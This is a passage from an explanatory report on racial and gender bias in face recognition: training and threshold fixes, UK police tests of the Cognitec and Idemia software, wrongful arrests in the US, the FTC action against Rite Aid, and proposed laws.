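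In use, however, a system compares two photographs with each other and not with centres. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, from August 2026, therefore adds a second error term that compares photographs directly. For a photograph a and one other photograph p of the same person, the term is

−ln [ e^(64 cos(a, p)) / (e^(64 cos(a, p)) + sum of e^(64 cos(a, x)) over photographs x of other people) ]

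This error is close to zero when p is much more similar to a than any stranger is. If the cosine of a and p is 0.5, a single stranger whose cosine with a is 0.4 gives an error of 0.002, while one whose cosine is 0.5 gives an error of 0.69. Training therefore works most strongly to separate the closest lookalikes, which are the pairs most likely to become false matches.

The method, called DeSCon, trains on batches of 256 photographs. Each batch includes pairs of photographs of the same person from every ethnic group. DeSCon-Hard compares each photograph only with the ten most similar photographs of other people in the same group. DeSCon-WG uses all the photographs of other people in that group, and DeSCon-All uses photographs of other people from every group.

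If the training set is unbalanced, DeSCon also multiplies each photograph's error by

total number of photographs / (number of groups × photographs in this group)

If four groups are given equal total weight, each photograph from a group with 10% of the photographs counts 2.5 times, and each one from a group with 40% counts 0.625 times.

The researchers trained a smaller and a larger network on BUPT-Balancedface and tested them on RFW, with one threshold for all groups. The gap is a Gini coefficient for false matches, scaled so that 1 means one group has all of them:

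| Method | True matches found, smaller network | Gap, smaller network | True matches found, larger network | Gap, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace alone | 74.1% | 0.64 | 75.4% | 0.88 |
| With DeSCon-All | 76.1% | 0.70 | 77.4% | 0.76 |
| With DeSCon-WG | 76.9% | 0.82 | 77.0% | 0.82 |
| With DeSCon-Hard | 74.7% | 0.58 | 75.8% | 0.64 |

All three versions found more true matches and narrowed the gap in missed matches, but only DeSCon-Hard narrowed the gap in false matches in both networks. The evidence on false matches is thin because the coefficients change in steps of about 0.06, as one would expect from just 11 false matches divided among four groups. Moving one of them to another group could account for the drop from 0.64 to 0.58. In the VGGFace2 tests, which compared far more pairs, DeSCon-Hard lowered the coefficient from 0.79 to 0.77 in the smaller network and from 0.87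 to 0.80 in the larger one.

A fairness method can also do well on one test and badly on another. With the smaller network, the competing method MixFairFace had the smallest gap in missed matches on RFW and found 77.2% of true matches. But on IJB-C it found only 73.4% of them, compared with 90.9% for ArcFace alone.

### Searching for a better network design

Networks also differ in architecture, the arrangement of their layers and connections. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 355 networks, using 29 architectures with various settings, on photo collections balanced by gender. A photograph counted as an error if its nearest neighbour showed someone else. They measured the gap between women and men by counting how many pictures of other people came too close to each photograph and comparing the averages for the two groups. Among reasonably accurate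 networks, the error rate and the gap were only weakly correlated (0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other), so choosing the most accurate design does not reliably give the smallest gap.

They then used a program to search for better designs. It started from one of the best architectures and varied the training settings and the three operations in the architecture's repeating block. Each operation had nine options, which gave 729 possible blocks. The program trained some candidates briefly and used the results to choose the next ones, looking for both low error and a small gap.

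On VGGFace2, the best new design had an error rate of 3.66% and a gap of 0.23. The architecture it started from had a gap of 0.27, but the paper gives its error rate as 3.56% in one table and 3.98% in another, so it is unclear whether the new design was more accurate. The search optimised only the gap between women and men, but when Dooley and colleagues tested the new designs on RFW, no other network they tried had both higher accuracy and a smaller racial gap. The project took 88,493 GPU hours.

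Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in architectures. Their experiments show that architecture affects bias, but not that it has a larger effect than data. Gwilliam and colleagues compared four training methods on the same architecture and found that the race of the people in the training photographs affected accuracy more than the method did.

### Separate thresholds

Owners of a finished system can set a different threshold for each group without changing the network. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising the average score between strangers by half a standard deviation increased false matches from 3.2 to 23 per 100,000. Suppose that scores between strangers average 0 in group A and 0.05 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a shared threshold of 0.40. Raising group B's threshold to 0.45 lowers its false match rate to 3.2 per 100,000, the same as group A's.

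The effect on missed matches depends on how the network scores two photographs of the same person. Suppose these scores have the same standard deviation and average 0.65 in group A:

| | Group A, threshold 0.40 | Group B, threshold 0.40 | Group B, threshold 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches per 100,000 | 3.2 | 23 | 3.2 |
| Missed matches per 1,000, if group B's same-person scores average 0.70 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
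| Missed matches per 1,000, if they average 0.65 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 23 |

If all of group B's scores are too high by 0.05, separate thresholds equalise both kinds of error. NIST's police photographs may be an example, since Black people had more false matches than White people but fewer missed matches. If only the scores for photos of different people are too high, separate thresholds leave group B with almost four times as many missed matches as group A.

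Separate thresholds also depend on each person's group, so the system's owner must store people's race or use software to infer it. If the software misclassifies someone from group B as a member of group A, that person faces the old rate of 23 false matches. Someone with one parent from each group has no obvious threshold. The list of groups is also debatable. The Federation of American Scientists asks whether Chinese and Japanese people would count as one category or two.

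### Calibration without race labels

Calibration converts a similarity score into the probability that two photographs show the same person. If the same conversion rule applies to every pair, and higher scores always mean higher probabilities, calibration cannot narrow a gap in error rates between groups. The rule leaves the pairs in the same order, so any threshold on the probability accepts exactly the same pairs as some threshold on the original score.

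Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, therefore take into account where the two faces lie in the vector space. In the simplest version of their method, m is the midpoint between the two vectors and s is their cosine:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · m + v × s + b))

The program learns w, v and b from pairs labelled as the same person or different people. The same cosine can then give a higher probability of a match in one region of the space than in another. The method needs no race labels, although the vectors still contain information about race that the rule can use. A second version also uses the distance from the midpoint to other midpoints, because groups with few training photographs tend to occupy sparser regions.

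The table gives the percentage of true matches that three networks found on RFW, at an overall false match rate of 0.1%:

| Network | No correction | Separate thresholds | Calibration, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 61.7 | 63.9 | 64.9 |
| AdaFace | 70.8 | 74.1 | 72.4 |
| MagFace | 49.6 | 52.1 | 46.6 |

Brown and Russell focus on a different measure, the chance that a random pair of photographs of the same person scores higher than a random pair of photographs of different people. For Asian faces, the group with the worst results under MagFace, calibration raised this from 94.2% to 96.0% without lowering it for any other group. But the network found fewer true matches overall at the strict threshold. The measure covers all possible thresholds, including ones too lenient for real use, so it can improve while a system gets worse at the threshold it uses.

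The method also needs enough representative pairs to learn from. Brown and Russell warn that the correction may not carry over to different cameras or populations.

### Successive versions of commercial systems

The Federation of American Scientists found that some companies had narrowed their demographic gaps. It started with the 20 most accurate systems in NIST's March 2025 table, which came from 12 companies. For the eight companies that had submitted at least four versions, it measured how the ratios of false match rates by region of birth, sex and age had changed over time.

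Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced all three ratios. Bias increased in Sensetime's systems, and the other four companies had mixed results. The Federation used correlations with time, which show how steady a trend is but not how large. With four versions, a ratio that varied at random would fall with each new version in one case out of 24.

A lower ratio could also mean that the best-served group has more false matches, rather than that the worst-served group has fewer, because NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate. Buyers can check this in the table, which lists the highest and lowest group rates for each algorithm as well as the ratio.

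### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term levelling down for making a better-served group worse off solely to reduce a gap, when this does nothing for anyone else. The two groups in the threshold example show how a ratio can hide it:

| Thresholds | False matches per 100,000, group A | False matches per 100,000, group B | Ratio |
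|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 for both | 3.2 | 23 | 7.3 |
| 0.40 for A, 0.45 for B | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 0.35 for A, 0.40 for B | 23 | 23 | 1 |
| 0.45 for both | 0.34 | 3.2 | 9.3 |

Lowering group A's threshold to 0.35 closes the gap in false matches as completely as raising group B's to 0.45, but it doesn't reduce group B's false matches. Raising the threshold to 0.45 for everyone reduces false matches in both groups but worsens the ratio between their false match rates.

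Zietlow and colleagues found that many fairness methods made classifiers of facial attributes less accurate for every group, and most of all for the group on which they had been most accurate, an extreme form of levelling down. Such methods often penalise differences between groups in errors on the training photographs, but a large network can learn those photographs almost perfectly, leaving hardly any errors to equalise. The differences appear only on new photographs, where a method can still shrink them by making the network less accurate overall.

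*Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (2020) reports that removing photographs of White people from the BUPT-Balancedface training set reduced measured bias, even though those photographs had helped the network recognise faces from all groups. Dooley and colleagues tested a method that mislabels some training photographs of the better-served gender. In one of their new network designs, it cut the gap between genders from 2.18 to 0.03 but raised the error rate from 3.25% to 5.20%. In another, it increased both the gap and the error rate.

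Evening out errors does not always have to reduce accuracy. Among the multimodal models that Öztürk and colleagues tested on IJB-C, the most accurate, FaceLLM-8B, also had the smallest gender gap.

To detect levelling down, a reader needs each group's error rates before and after the change, at the threshold the system will use. Published results often leave these out. The DeSCon paper gives only summary coefficients for the gaps, so readers cannot tell which groups gained. A drop in overall accuracy can still signal a problem. In the paper's tests with unbalanced training data, a competing method called RamFace narrowed the gap in false matches on RFW from 0.64 to 0.58, but the share of true matches found fell from 78.5% to 71.8%.

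Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for the worst-served group, because it rises only when the system improves for that group. *CIFA* (2026), a study of face classifiers, reports both this accuracy and the gap between groups. On one dataset, giving small groups more weight in training raised the lowest group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.2%, although a different method narrowed the gap most.

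Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equal rates. (Russell co-wrote this paper, Zietlow's study and the calibration study, so the three are not independent support for worst-group measures.) In the threshold example, a limit of five false matches per 100,000 would allow a shared threshold of 0.45, despite the higher ratio, and nobody would need to record or guess anyone's race. But group A's missed matches would rise from 6.2 to 23 per 1,000, an increase that matters more at a border gate than in a shop looking for suspected thieves.

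## From a false match to a police search or arrest

In 2024, British police had to choose between two thresholds after learning that their main face recognition system falsely matched some groups much more often than others. The system searches the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a probe image of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a phone, and the software lists the most similar faces. According to POST, which prepares research briefings for the UK Parliament, an operator then checks the matches and passes them to the investigating officers. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, as opposed to live facial recognition, which scans people as they walk past a camera.

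### How the police software performed

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software, which is made by Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers, who were either actors and extras from agencies or police cadets under 18, and searched for matches in a database of about 180,000 images. Nearly all of these images were real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. The database had about 30,000 photographs for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or White). "Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background.

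In 3,513 searches the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The laboratory then repeated the analysis at five thresholds to measure false positives as well. The table gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR) for everyone and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) by group, in per cent:

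| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At 0.80, Black men had an FPIR of only 0.4%, so the figure for Black people as a group comes almost entirely from women. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software no longer found everyone equally well. It found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of White volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. Black men had the lowest rate, 83.0%.

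The comparison between Black and White women depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.80, Black women's FPIR was about 99 times that of White women (9.9% and 0.1%). At 0.70 it was only about five times as high, but the gap had grown from 10 to 57 percentage points. The ratio of 99 is imprecise because White volunteers probably produced a single false positive at 0.80 and the figure for Black women is based on 60 people. That figure has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Even so, the difference between the ethnic groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

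The real database is about 106 times as large as the one in the test. If comparisons were independent and the mix of people stayed the same, an FPIR of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in the real database, according to the formula for one-to-many searches. A test result of zero could still be too low. If the true rate were 0.05%, 3,914 independent searches would produce no false positives about one time in seven, and that rate would grow to about 5% in the full database.

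### Who appears on the list

When police search for an unknown suspect, a false match harms the stranger whose photograph the software returns. It does not harm the person in the probe image, who may even benefit if guilty. The laboratory calculated each FPIR by the group of the person in the probe image, but most of the strangers the software returns belong to the same group. An FPIR of 9.9% for Black women therefore mainly reflects a risk to other Black women whose photographs are in the database.

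Some of the people at risk have no criminal record. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database includes many people who were never charged with a crime. The High Court ruled in 2012 that police must delete unlawfully held custody images, but a former biometrics commissioner estimated in 2023 that several million were probably still in the database, according to Computer Weekly.

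The choice of suspects to search for adds another disparity. If police search for Black men more often than their share of the population would predict, Black men in the database will appear on more lists, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect by changing the weight of each group's searches. In one version the probe images followed the population of England and Wales, and in another they followed arrests. The table shows who the top-ranked strangers were at a threshold of 0.70:

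| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top-ranked strangers, searches weighted by population | Share of top-ranked strangers, searches weighted by arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 17% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 15% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 5% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 33% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 16% | 29% |

Most people arrested are men, so men's shares rise when the searches follow arrests. The share for White men almost doubles, but the share for Black men more than triples. The laboratory concludes that the mix of probe images can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

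The last column shows both effects. Black women make up 1% of arrests but 9% of the top-ranked strangers, partly because a sixth of the photographs in the test database show Black women. The real database presumably contains many more White men, who would account for a larger share of the false matches.

### A stricter threshold for one month

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey), a December 2025 investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered them to use a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, according to the council's documents. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the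 order ended the following month.

Judging the decision would require knowing how many of the missing matches were correct, but the two percentages combine correct matches with false ones. In the laboratory's test, even the threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches. The real loss was probably greater, because police images are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told the reporters that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

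The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the delay disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

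### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, which the laboratory tested on the same volunteers. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no stranger scored above 3,051. Any threshold in that gap, such as 3,500, gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group. (Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's.)

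Results differed between groups at thresholds outside the gap. At a lenient threshold with an overall FPIR of 2%, the FPIR was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. This ratio of about 3.5 is far below the Cognitec software's ratio at a similar overall FPIR, and the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. At a strict threshold with an overall TPIR of 95%, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of White and 92.5% of Black volunteers. It found 90.2% of Black women.

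The gap may not persist in real use, because the full database contains closer lookalikes and poor probe images lower the scores of correct matches. The laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. Its test supports the claim that the new algorithm is much better, but not the Home Office's claim in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that the algorithm is "without bias".

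The new algorithm is also late. In 2025 the Home Office expected police to start using it in 2026, but in November 2026 the department announced that forces could introduce the algorithm "from next year".

### What the inspectors found in November 2026

The Home Office first responded to the bias by saying that people check the results. In its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, it wrote that police were confident that training and established procedures protected the public. It also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look into the matter.

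The inspectorate reported on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a match, and in a few cases officers relied on the result so heavily that they acted inappropriately. Users had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

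These findings cast doubt on the Home Office's confidence in its safeguards but do not show how often the safeguards fail, which is hard to find out because records are poor. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face recognition vendor CaraComp, reports that the inspectors found police do not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of the reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the regulator's own audits of several forces in 2026 found better compliance with data protection rules in live use than in retrospective use.

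Police are running more searches, partly because the inspectorate urged them to. In 2025 it told forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search for every suitable image before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Police ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024 and 291,341 in the year to March 2026. According to CaraComp, 74% of the searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. This is well above the 56% before the stricter threshold, which suggests that the current setting is not strict.

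### Two wrongful arrests in the United States

Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit, was the first American known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false face match. In October 2018 a thief stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A security contractor gave police a copy of the surveillance video, and the Michigan State Police searched its photograph database for a match to a still from the video. The search returned an old driver's licence photograph of Williams. The resulting report included a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest.

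A detective then showed a line-up of Williams's photograph and five others to the contractor, who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Nobody had first asked him where he was on the day of the theft. During questioning, Williams held the picture of the thief next to his own face to show that they were different people. Prosecutors dropped the case, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and changed its rules.

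New York police made similar mistakes in 2025, the New York Times reported that August. In February, a woman told police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her in a Manhattan building. Face recognition software compared a grainy camera image with police photographs and returned six candidates, all Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. An examiner chose Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert Williams, and warned that the match was not grounds for an arrest. The woman then picked him out of a photo line-up.

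She had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall who weighed about 160 pounds. Trevis Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds. His phone's location data placed him about 12 miles away at the time. Police still arrested him in April and jailed him for more than two days. Prosecutors dropped the charge in July. If police had checked his height in their own records, they would have had serious reason to doubt the match. They could also have sought evidence from his phone records or the delivery company's staff before arresting him.

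In both cases, the line-ups only appeared to confirm the match independently. Suppose that one man in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a witness. A man whom police suspect for some other reason, such as a fingerprint, is very unlikely to be such a lookalike. But a database of a million men contains about ten, and the software is designed to put them at the top of its list. If a witness then picks one of them, the choice mostly repeats the software's finding that he looks like the culprit.

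### Why the known cases do not give an error rate

The Innocence Project, an American group that works to free wrongly convicted people, knew of seven confirmed misidentifications in early 2024, six of them involving Black people. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests. More have come to light since, including the arrest of Trevis Williams and the case of a grandmother who, according to CaraComp, spent six months in jail. These counts are minimums, because a suspect may never learn that police used face recognition, and an innocent person may plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence.

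Calculating an error rate also requires a total to divide by, and American police publish few figures on their searches. Even with a known total, such as the roughly 26,000 New York searches in CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), a researcher would still need to know how many searches led to an arrest and how many of those arrests were wrong.

The error rate of a face recognition system can be far higher when errors are divided by the number of alerts rather than the number of faces scanned. In a trial of live face recognition in Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. That is about one error per 153,000 faces scanned. If there was one correct alert for each arrest and no others, nine of 131 alerts were wrong, or about 7%. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated their error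 rate.

The racial make-up of the American cases raises the same difficulty. If half the people arrested after a face search were Black, and errors were equally likely for everyone, there would be about a 6% chance that at least six of seven wrongful arrests involved Black people. If 80% were Black, the chance would be 58%. The cases are consistent with the higher false match rates that NIST measured for Black people, but they could also result from police searching for Black suspects more often. Publicity may also play a part, since lawyers and journalists have looked for cases that illustrate racial bias.

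### Human review

A spokesperson for the Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that there is "human involvement in every step of the process". How much protection a reviewer offers depends first on how many false matches reach the reviewer. Take the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.75, and suppose that half of the people in the probe images are in the database. The laboratory's rates then give these results for 1,000 searches, counting one match per search:

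| People in the probe images | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 498 | 66 | 12% |
| White women | 495 | 16 | 3% |
| Black women | 498 | 193 | 28% |

If a reviewer rejected two-thirds of the false matches in every group, about 5 would remain for White women and 64 for Black women, the same ratio as before. To remove the disparity, reviewers would have to be much better at rejecting false matches of Black women than of White women, even though false matches of Black women are often the closest lookalikes.

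Experiments suggest that the task is hard even for people who do it every day. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues asked people to find a target among the candidates that a passport fraud system had returned. Students got more than half of the adult faces wrong. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better, while specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. A "trained officer" may therefore be far less reliable than a specialist.

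A second reviewer helps only if the two judge separately. If each would accept a particular lookalike 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept him 4% of the time. But if the same resemblance misleads both, or the second reviewer knows what the first decided, the figure could be close to 20%. Reviewers who compare only faces also cannot notice that a suspect is eight inches too tall or was in another town. An investigator has to check those facts, but may treat the reviewers' approval as conclusive.

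### Rite Aid

Shops can act on a false match without involving an investigator. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the FTC's complaint, the company used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. It built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality images from security cameras or employees' phones. When the software reported a match, staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one shop, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

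The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, did not keep poor images out of the database and barely trained its staff to recognise false matches. Over five days, the system sent more than 900 alerts for the same image from over 130 shops across the country. No single person could have visited all those shops in that time, but the system had no effective check to catch the error.

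According to the complaint, false matches at Rite Aid were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in mostly White areas. About 80% of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where White people were the largest group, but only about 40% of the shops with face recognition were in such areas. Customers in other areas were therefore scanned more often, and each scan was more likely to produce a false match.

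Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said the programme was a pilot it had ended years earlier, but it agreed to a settlement. The settlement banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

### Standards, corroboration, warrants or bans

The Home Office wants independent testing of all such technology for bias by age, sex and race. This would address the Cognitec software's unequal false matches, provided the test uses realistic images, a large enough database and the threshold that police use. Without the last condition, a system could pass at one threshold and police could use it at another. In 2024 police had a threshold with much less bias and gave it up, so someone would also need the power to enforce the threshold set by a standard.

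Rules on corroboration apply at a later stage, when an officer decides whether to act on a match. The British inspectors stress the need for further enquiries before any enforcement action. In both American cases, detectives sought confirmation and got it from a line-up, which suggests that such a rule must specify what counts as corroboration. Under Robert Williams's settlement with Detroit, police there may not arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They also need other reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before putting them in a line-up.

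A warrant requirement would mean that a judge had to approve each search beforehand. It could limit searches to serious crimes, and fewer searches would produce fewer false matches. But the judge would rule before there was a match to assess, so police would still need to corroborate any match. British police now run about 800 retrospective searches a day, and requiring a judge's approval for each would either slow investigations or become a formality. The Home Office therefore asked, in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, whether only certain uses should need approval from someone more senior or independent.

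Supporters of a ban think none of these measures goes far enough. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, presents the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that police use is too dangerous whether or not the technology is fully accurate. Part of the argument concerns surveillance, and another part is that even an accurate system can disproportionately affect groups that police watch more closely.

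Police in South Wales can photograph someone with a smartphone and search for the face immediately, so a false match harms the person in front of them. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, reports that 24% of the people whom officers chose to scan in 2025 came from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the population. Dividing each group's share of scans by its share of the population gives 24/7 = 3.4 for ethnic minorities and 76/93 = 0.82 for White people, so an ethnic minority resident was about four times as likely as a White resident to be scanned. Even if the software made errors at the same rate for everyone, ethnic minority residents would still experience about four times as many errors per person.

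Population may be the wrong baseline if groups differ in how often officers have grounds to stop them. Ethnic minorities made up 11% of arrests in the area, and the ratio falls from about 4.2 to 2.6 when measured against arrests instead of population. But arrests depend on where police patrol and whom they stop, so they are not a neutral baseline either. The numbers are also small, since officers scanned 271 people in the year. The force acknowledged concerns about disproportionality and is reviewing its approach.

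The argument against a ban is that face recognition helps police solve crimes. The Home Office credits fixed live cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also cites a 10.5% fall in crime there compared with the previous year, although a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to the cameras. A ban would lose arrests like these. Better software would reduce false matches, but it wouldn't change whom police choose to search for. Testing the software and corroborating its matches is therefore a reasonable response to errors, but addressing unequal policing requires limits on the searches themselves.

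### Rules in force

Britain has no law specifically about police face recognition. The inspectors found "no comprehensive statutory framework", and the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch makes the same complaint in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026). Police must still follow general laws on data protection, human rights and equality. Equality law requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its live face recognition system was biased by race or sex.

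In the United States, no federal law specifically governs police use of face recognition, and the rules vary by state and city. Since October 2024, Maryland has limited face searches to certain crimes, and a match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, the standard of evidence for an arrest. Montana requires a warrant for most face searches. San Francisco banned police from using the technology in 2019, and courts can enforce Detroit's settlement until 2028. The FTC brought its case against Rite Aid under a general law against unfair business practices, which does not cover police.

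Since February 2025, the European Union has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. The ban does not cover searches of existing photographs.

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced its own law. Under the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), police and other public bodies would have specific powers and duties, and an independent body would monitor them. If a police force broke the rules, this body could ask a court to stop the force from using the technology. A code of practice would set detailed standards for police, and a separate code would cover businesses such as shops. Police could use the technology only when officers believe wanted people could be in an area, a condition that fits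 live cameras but makes little sense for a search of custody photographs.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asks who will decide whether a particular technology works well enough to use, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. The answers depend on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.
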